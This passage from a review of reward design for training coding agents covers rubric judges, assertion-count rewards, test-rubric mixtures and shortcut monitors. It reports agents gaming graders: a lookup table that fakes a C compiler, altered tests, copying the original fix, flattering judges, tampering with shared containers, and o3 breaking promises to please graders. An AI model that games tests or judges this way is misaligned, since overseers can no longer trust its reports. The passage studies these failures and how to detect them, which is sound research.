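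| Relevance of the agent's tests | A test that shows the bug before the fix and checks the behavior again afterward | 0.18 |
| Coverage | Edge cases as well as the main case | 0.12 |
| Rigor | Precise checks instead of a script that just prints "passed" | 0.15 |
| Discrimination | Tests that a wrong or incomplete patch would fail | 0.14 |
| Regression guard | A run of the existing tests to catch damage | 0.12 |
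| Integrity of verification | Checks that really ran, with failures acted on before submission | 0.14 |

The last six dimensions carry 85% of the weight. A perfect patch that the agent never tested would score only 0.15. An attempt that gets 0.3 for a poor fix and 0.8 for everything else would score about 0.73, even if its patch fails the hidden tests. When every attempt in a group fails, this rubric mainly rewards checking and does not directly measure how close the code is to working.

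The judge's instructions separate this process score from the test result as far as possible. The judge may lower the score only for how the agent responded to evidence, such as ignoring a failed test and submitting anyway. An error message in the record does not count against the agent by itself, because agents hit many harmless errors while exploring. The judge must also cite specific steps to support its verdicts.

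The process score is not fully separate from the official tests. Where reference material is available, the judge receives the names of those tests and the original fix, but may use them only to assess the relevance and coverage of the agent's own tests and how well they distinguish correct code from faulty code. The judge must not require the same fix or penalize the agent for not running tests it could not see. The reference material helps the judge decide more reliably whether a test targets the right behavior, but it also lets faults in the official tests affect the process score.

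These SWE-bench Verified results are averaged over three evaluation runs. All start from the same Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.4% |
| Test reward with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Test reward with guidance from a larger model | 69.3% |
| Training with the process rubric | 69.7% |

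The training that included the rubric improved the starting model by 8.3 points. Without the rubric, training with the test reward and balanced groups improved it by 7.7 points, a difference of only three tasks out of 500. The runs also differed in more than the rubric. For instance, the run with guidance from a larger model did not use balanced groups. The results show that training with a process rubric can work well, but they don't isolate what the rubric contributed.

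During training, the judge's average score rose to 0.76 while the share of solved tasks rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%. *Orchard* concludes that the agent became better at both solving tasks and checking its work. The evidence for better checking is weaker because it comes from the same judge that supplied the reward, whereas separate tests measure the solve rate. Human reviewers could resolve this by comparing a sample of early and late trajectories without knowing which were which.

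### Learning from failed attempts without a rubric

The guidance from a larger model also lets the smaller model learn from groups in which every attempt fails. The teacher is a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. For each token the smaller model writes, the training procedure compares the probabilities the two models assign to it and moves the smaller model toward the teacher, so a failed attempt can supply thousands of small corrections.

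Without any test reward, this method raised the solve rate from 61.4% to between 65.2% and 66.1%, depending on the formula used to compare the models. Combining it with the test reward gave 69.3%. The method needs no written criteria, but it needs a teacher that is better at the task. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have one, and a teacher that also fails the task may guide the student toward the same mistake.

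*Orchard* also looked for useful stretches within failed attempts. The model that had produced each failed attempt was given the full record and the test result, and it estimated how likely the attempt had been to succeed at a number of steps. If the estimate rose from 0.40 to 0.50 when the agent found the right file and fell to 0.25 after a bad edit, the smaller model would learn to imitate the search but not the edit. The median useful stretch was about two steps long.

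In supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate examples, a model trained on 32,000 successful trajectories solved 59.3% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding stretches from about 32,000 failed trajectories raised this to 61.2%. A model can therefore learn something useful from failed attempts, but the comparison does not show that they are as useful as more successes, because the second model trained on additional data.

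The estimates rose and then fell in 98.9% of the failed trajectories, but this may mostly show that the estimating model followed its instructions. It was told to start between 0.3 and 0.5, lower the value at the critical mistake and finish below 0.2. The researchers take the pattern as a sign that the estimates track real progress, but the gain in solved tasks is better evidence of that.

### Counting passed checks instead

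Tests can also give partial credit on their own if they report each check separately. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, published by Tencent in September, trained an agent this way to carry out long tasks on a Linux command line. Each task comes with a program that makes a number of assertions, which are single checks such as whether a file exists or a command gives the right output. The reward is

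$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

where $P$ is the number of assertions that pass. No model judges the attempt. If the program produces no readable report, the reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues count the assertions that pass instead of using the share that pass because they designed harder tasks to have more assertions. Passing 10 of 20 assertions on a hard task earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1. By share, both would earn 0.5. The count is fairer only if each assertion represents a similar amount of work, which they describe as a rough design principle. Oddly, completely solving the median task, which has four assertions, earns 0.2, while solving a task whose report is missing earns 1.

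Under GRPO, the choice between a count and a share would make no difference. All attempts in a group face the same task, so dividing by 20 or by the task's own number of assertions changes every reward by the same factor, which cancels. It matters here because T1 uses PPO, another training method. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from what has happened so far. With T1's settings, the advantage at step $t$ is

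$$A_t = r - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the critic expects 0.30. An attempt that passes eight assertions earns 0.40 and gets an advantage of 0.10, even if it fails the task as a whole. One attempt per task is enough, because the comparison is with the prediction and not with other attempts. However, if every attempt at a task earns 0, the critic learns to expect 0 and the signal again disappears.

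In smaller trial runs, Yang and colleagues found that a critic could get better at predicting rewards without the agent earning higher ones. They concluded that a critic can't reveal progress that the tests never reward, and then focused on the tasks and their checks.

The main run started from a version of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model that already solved 49.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It reached 56.2% after 10 training steps and 64.0% after 110. The 64.0% figure is probably a little high, because it is the best of several checkpoints that the researchers compared on the same benchmark. The agent also improved from 28.3% to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, and its average partial score on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench rose from 23.6 to 27.9.

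An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and a less stable training setup. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison in which only the reward changes. T1 therefore shows that a recipe with partial credit from tests can work on long tasks, but not how much of the improvement came from the partial credit.

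The researchers also tried GRPO with the same count of assertions. The agent solved 46 of 89 tasks after both 10 and 20 steps, and its reward showed no upward trend. They explain that groups in which all attempts earn the same reward still provide no learning signal, repeated attempts at one task leave less computing time for others, and each group has to wait for its slowest attempt. Two evaluations from a short run are only modest evidence against GRPO, but they suggest that partial credit is not enough to make group comparisons work on long tasks.

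Assertion counts are more repeatable than rubric scores, because running the program again normally gives the same count. But assertions would give little or no credit to the budget program with one misspelled import. Adding rubric credit can help most on tasks where even detailed tests give nearly every attempt the same low score.

T1 still depends on a model's judgment, but applies it before training. A model audits the tasks and rejects those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution or checks too weak to confirm that the goal was met. The audit gives its largest weight, 20%, to whether the instructions match the checks. Judging each task instead of every attempt takes less compute and is easier to inspect. The agent being trained also can't influence verdicts made before its training began.

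### The hardest tasks often never reach training

To select tasks for reinforcement learning, *Orchard* ran a model eight times on each candidate and kept the roughly 2,000 tasks that the model solved at least once but no more than half the time. A task with a true success rate of 5% would fail this filter about two-thirds of the time. Shum and colleagues also removed problems that were too easy or too hard. Both experiments therefore test denser rewards mainly on tasks that the agent can sometimes solve, where the tests already provide some signal.

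Filtering out tasks that no agent solves is reasonable because many of them have faulty tests. But rubric credit could be especially helpful on those tasks. On the Django date task, for example, training could have favored the nine fixes that only the rubric accepted over fixes that really failed. If the task description is misleading, however, it may mislead the judge as well as the agent. A filter based only on the number of passes can't distinguish tasks with faulty tests or misleading descriptions from sound tasks that are hard.

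Filtering can also happen during training. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, T1 starts more attempts than it needs, uses the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one step, it cancelled 48 of 561. Yang and colleagues warn that the cancelled attempts come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, and that partial credit cannot help when an attempt is never graded.

T1's results by difficulty fit this concern, though they don't establish the cause. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 58% to 78% on the tasks that Terminal-Bench 2.1 classes as medium, but only from 30% to 33% on the hard ones.

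## Does mixing tests and rubric items make a grader harder to game?

Mixing tests and rubric items can make a grader harder to game, but this depends on how the grader combines them. If an attempt has to satisfy both the tests and the judge that scores the rubric items, an agent that exploits a weakness in one still has to satisfy the other. An agent can raise its grade by exploiting either one if the grader simply adds the two scores.

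Agents game tests and judges in different ways. They can pass tests without doing the work by storing the expected answers, altering the tests or finding the original fix online. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes gaming as explicit in test-based training and subtler in rubric-based training, where flattery, self-praise and padding appear.

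The main argument for mixing is that tests and rubric items can each catch cheating that the other misses. A program that looks up stored answers would fail a rubric item that requires it to compute them, and a flattering message cannot make a broken program pass its tests. The argument against mixing is that, if the tests are sound, the agent can raise its grade only by writing code that works, but adding a rubric lets it also gain by persuading the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that training can teach a model to please its grader. A late version of o3 without safety training broke a promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, compared with 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

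### What a trick earns under each rule

Suppose an agent's unfinished work passes 60% of the tests and meets 50% of the rubric items without cheating. The table shows the score if the agent also games the tests, the judge or both to get full marks.

| Rule | Honest | Tests tricked | Judge tricked | Both tricked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.7 tests, 0.3 rubric) | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
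| Product | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Tests as a gate, then the rubric | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Everything mandatory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each trick produces a gain on its own under the sum. The test gate removes the gain from tricking only the judge, but it raises the gain from tricking the tests to 0.50, up from 0.28. Making everything mandatory is the only scheme in which neither trick produces a gain by itself.

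A capable agent can still profit under the mandatory rule. Suppose a task has six mandatory criteria, and the agent meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. The expected score is the product of the six probabilities, so it rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[S]}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

If the score were a simple average, the rate would always be 1/6, or about 0.17. Under the mandatory rule, it is 0.03 for an agent that meets each of the other criteria half the time and 0.77 for one that meets each of them 95% of the time. So a weak agent gains almost nothing from faking one criterion, while a strong agent that fakes the only one it cannot meet gains most of the full reward. The same formula applies to honest improvement, so a weak agent also gets little reward for real progress.

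*SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a compromise in training coding agents. If $s$ is the rubric score, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a failed attempt earns at most 0.3 and a passing one at least 0.7. An agent cannot talk a failed attempt past a passing one, though the judge still decides everything when a whole group fails. But an agent that tricks the tests gets 0.7 however badly it does on the rubric.

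Compared with training on tests alone, this reward raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model and from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per task, so they did not learn to get higher scores from the judge by making longer attempts. But the rubric can include a step limit, which would reward brevity directly. Neither the solve rate nor the token count would show whether a model had gamed the tests.

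### Checking the incentives before training

Developers can check a grader for exploitable tricks without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study of medical answers, edited an untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, which is a rough estimate of the noise.

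| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same items in all-or-nothing groups | Groups with failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

When item scores were summed, an answer could score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining a medical term. Grouping the items removed the reward for the added term but did not increase the penalty for deleting the advice. Only the version with failure conditions, which cancel a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, clearly penalized both the deletion and an unnecessary test.

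A similar check would work for code. Developers could add confident comments to finished patches, or remove an essential safety check, and see whether the grade changes only when it should. FrontierCode describes a related method, which is to attack its own graders before release. Models can still learn tricks during training that neither method covers.

### When agents can see the tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of long programs. They work at Weco AI and included its search method, AIDE, among those they tested. In each of the 30 tasks, an agent builds a program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a common data format, to 110,000 lines, for an operating system kernel.

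The agent can run a set of visible tests as often as it likes, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then use several features together. On the database task, for example, the visible tests join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, and a hidden test does all three in one query. The measure of gaming is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

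Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs with agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models. In most settings, the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. The average gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Weaker models generally had larger gaps, so these figures probably overstate the problem for agents from late 2026.

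The gap also grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's length (the paper's abstract gives 28), so this figure describes bad cases, not typical ones. Length was only a rough predictor, with an R² of 0.21. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

The most blatant case came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. The agent stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method discarded that version because its visible score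 was lower.

Adding a rubric would not necessarily have led the search to choose the real compiler. Suppose a perfect judge gave the real compiler a rubric score of 1 and the lookup table a score of 0. With weights of 0.7 for the visible tests and 0.3 for the rubric, the lookup table would score 0.679 and the real compiler 0.671, so the search would still choose the lookup table. Multiplying the test and rubric scores would instead give the lookup table 0 and the real compiler 0.53. Hidden tests can distinguish the two programs without a judge, as long as the agent never sees those tests.

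Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate gaming, but their measure counts it.

The measure also counts ordinary omissions. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside SpecBench, under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came from the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs. Its developers had used a test suite that contained only valid programs, so they had no signal that this behavior was missing. A gap is therefore evidence that the visible score is misleading, but not always that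 the agent exploited it. A small gap can also mislead, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

More visible tests helped on some tasks but not on others. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but nothing has signaled that it should, and can widen the gap when the work itself is too hard.

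In an earlier study by the same team, printed in the paper's appendix, agents tried to improve a public score on two sets of optimization problems. The researchers counted a run as gaming if the public score improved but a more demanding private score did not. In one version, the model reviewed its own history for signs of gaming whenever the public score reached a new high. This cut gaming from 78.5% to 59.1% on tasks about speeding up GPU code, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other set. The review gave the model advice without changing the score, so the score still rewarded gaming.

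Independent judges may do better. Zhao and colleagues cite Gabor and colleagues (2025), who found that model judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did on short programming problems. But they also cite Deshpande and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the gaming in their collection of 517 trajectories.

### Monitoring how the agent passed

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describe training with both tests and a monitor that checks the agent's trajectory for shortcuts such as copying the original fix.

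The team first made some shortcuts harder by removing later changes from each project's history, which could reveal the fix, and turning off network access for tasks that did not need it. They then reviewed attempts by a Qwen model, 59.99% of which passed. Attempts in which the agent had altered tests passed less often, at 47.29%, but the 4.32% of attempts in which it had retrieved parts of the solution passed 72.34% of the time. These correlations suggest that looking up the answer still helped agents pass, though agents may take shortcuts more often on some kinds of task.

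During training, the monitor checks the agent's commands, network use and file edits against a list of suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original pull request. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, an agentic reviewer examines recent attempts and adds new recurring shortcuts to the list.

Unlike an ordinary rubric, the monitor can only take reward away, so an agent can't earn points from it by appearing diligent. However, the monitor still gives agents an incentive to use shortcuts that it doesn't detect.

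The table compares a model trained without the monitor to one trained with it. A clean pass is an attempt that passes the tests without triggering the monitor. The first column is the sum of the other two.

| Benchmark | All passes | Passes with a detected shortcut | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.84% → 65.68% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.49% → 67.17% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% |
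| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.04% → 50.40% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% |
| Average | 68.79% → 61.09% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% |

The monitor lowered the model's test score by almost eight points but raised its clean score by about 20 points. A developer who tracked only the tests might have chosen the model that used shortcuts in two-fifths of its passes.

The nearly complete disappearance of known shortcuts is well supported, but the 20-point gain in honest work is less certain because the same monitor both shaped the training and defined which passes were clean. If the model learned shortcuts that matched none of the monitor's patterns, passes that used them would count as clean. The measure can also be too harsh, since an agent that looked something up might have solved the task without it. Testing both models in an environment where they could not reach the solutions would show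 how much of the improvement was real.

### When agents learn what a judge overlooks

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured the gaming of judges more independently in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge supplying the reward. Every 25 training steps, they gave three stronger models the rubric items for which the model being trained had newly earned credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

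With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the stronger models on 82.9% of medical verdicts, compared with 92.1% for the strong judge. Those agreement rates alone would not have predicted how large the difference in wrong credits would become.

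Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. About a third of the wrong credits came from accepting part of a requirement as the whole, and another third came from crediting something the answer never stated. In a coding rubric, narrower items and evidence from running the code could prevent some of these mistakes.

A better judge cannot correct a rubric that leaves out something important. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Items that gave credit for including particular content carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, so longer answers with more claims could earn more credit even when their overall quality fell. A coding rubric that only gave credit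 for adding tests would have the same weakness. Running those tests on deliberately broken code, as SWE Atlas does, greatly reduces the credit that worthless tests can earn.

### Judging a web page by using it

The Qwen Team saw a similar problem when training models to build web pages. They began with static judges, which assess a page from fixed screenshots and its source code. A checklist averaging 25.9 items per task covered areas such as function, layout and visual quality. The judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But in head-to-head comparisons, which matter more for reinforcement learning, the judges agreed with people only 34–41% of the time.

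When static judges supplied the reward, the models wrote more and more code. The Qwen Team attribute this to the judges scoring longer code higher, whether or not the extra length improved the page.

In the team's interactive judge, one model reads the checklist and information about the page, then plans a series of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and another model scores the recording against the checklist. The judge still receives the source code, but it can compare what the code appears to do with what happened on the page, so a button with two hundred lines of code behind it should earn no credit for function if clicking it does nothing.

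With the interactive judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks than those trained with either of two static judges. Using the same judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples raised another model's score from 78 to 84 on a benchmark with human evaluators. The human scores are useful because they do not come from the judge, but selecting examples puts less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does.

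Longer code is not always a sign of gaming, and keeping it from getting longer does not always restore quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's answers were four times as long after training, but shortening them by 42% did not make them as good as before. The web-page result is more convincing because the scores improved as well. It suggests that evidence from running the program can make rubric verdicts harder to game, even when the formula has no separate test score.

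Other researchers have changed what the judge sees or scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to items that a program can check and, for each of the others, shows the judge only the context it needs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a different random part of the rubric at each training step but applies the same part to every attempt at a task. A stock feature, such as a tidy summary at the start of every answer, then earns credit less reliably. However, random selection can drop the most important item from a step, so this method is poorly suited to mandatory safety checks.

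### Keeping the agent away from the grader

An agent that can edit files may be able to interfere with the grader. This is a particular risk in sudo L7 because the judge inspects and runs the code in the same container (an isolated computing environment) that the agent used. Heiner and colleagues describe several safeguards.

The benchmark copies the rubric into the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read the items and write its report to match them. The agent also has no access to the project's later history or to the wider internet.

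The judge reads the test output alongside the agent's code changes, so if an agent rewrote a test to always pass, the judge could see both the pass and the rewritten test. This is an advantage of using tests as evidence rather than in a fixed formula, which would count the pass. However, the judge still has to notice the rewritten test, which is harder when the agent has made many edits.

The system also records signs of tampering, such as changes to the grading program or to the settings that control how edits appear. It stops programs the agent left running, ignores instructions the agent left in files for other agents, and takes the grade directly from the judge's output instead of a file the agent could have changed.

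Heiner and colleagues do not report how often attempts triggered the tampering flags, or the results of any deliberate attempt to defeat the safeguards. The safeguards also do not stop an agent from influencing the judge through its trajectory and final report, which the judge has to read. The mandatory items on honest reporting are a partial defense if the judge checks the agent's claims.

### Which mixtures have faced training pressure?

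A grader that works well on a benchmark may still fail in training, so the table separates combinations that researchers have used in reinforcement learning from those with only published benchmark results.

| Combination | Published use | Evidence about gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and a behavior monitor (*The Verification Horizon*) | Training | Detected shortcuts nearly disappeared, according to the monitor itself |
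| Rubric items with evidence from a live page (*The Verification Horizon*) | Training | Code length stayed stable and test scores rose |
| Tests and a rubric score, with a margin (*SWE-TRACE*) | Training | Solve rate and token use only |
| Tests and a rubric for careful work (*Orchard*) | Training | Solve rate and the training judge's own scores |
| Mandatory tests and rubric items (SWE Atlas) | Benchmark | No test under training pressure |
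| Blocking criteria of several kinds (FrontierCode) | Benchmark | Attacks by task authors and an agent before release |
| Test output as evidence for a judge (sudo L7) | Benchmark | Safeguards and tampering flags |

Researchers have mostly trained with the more permissive combinations. *Orchard* and *SWE-TRACE* both use a rubric to add detail to the test reward, and neither reports an independent measure of gaming. The strict rules, which should be hardest to exploit with a single trick, have been used mainly to rank finished models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares combination rules during training, but on medical answers and without executable tests.

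Models tested on a benchmark such as sudo L7 have usually had little chance to learn how its judge tends to score. If a developer trained an agent on the benchmark's continuous reward instead of its strict pass rule, the agent could increase its reward with tricks that earn only partial credit.
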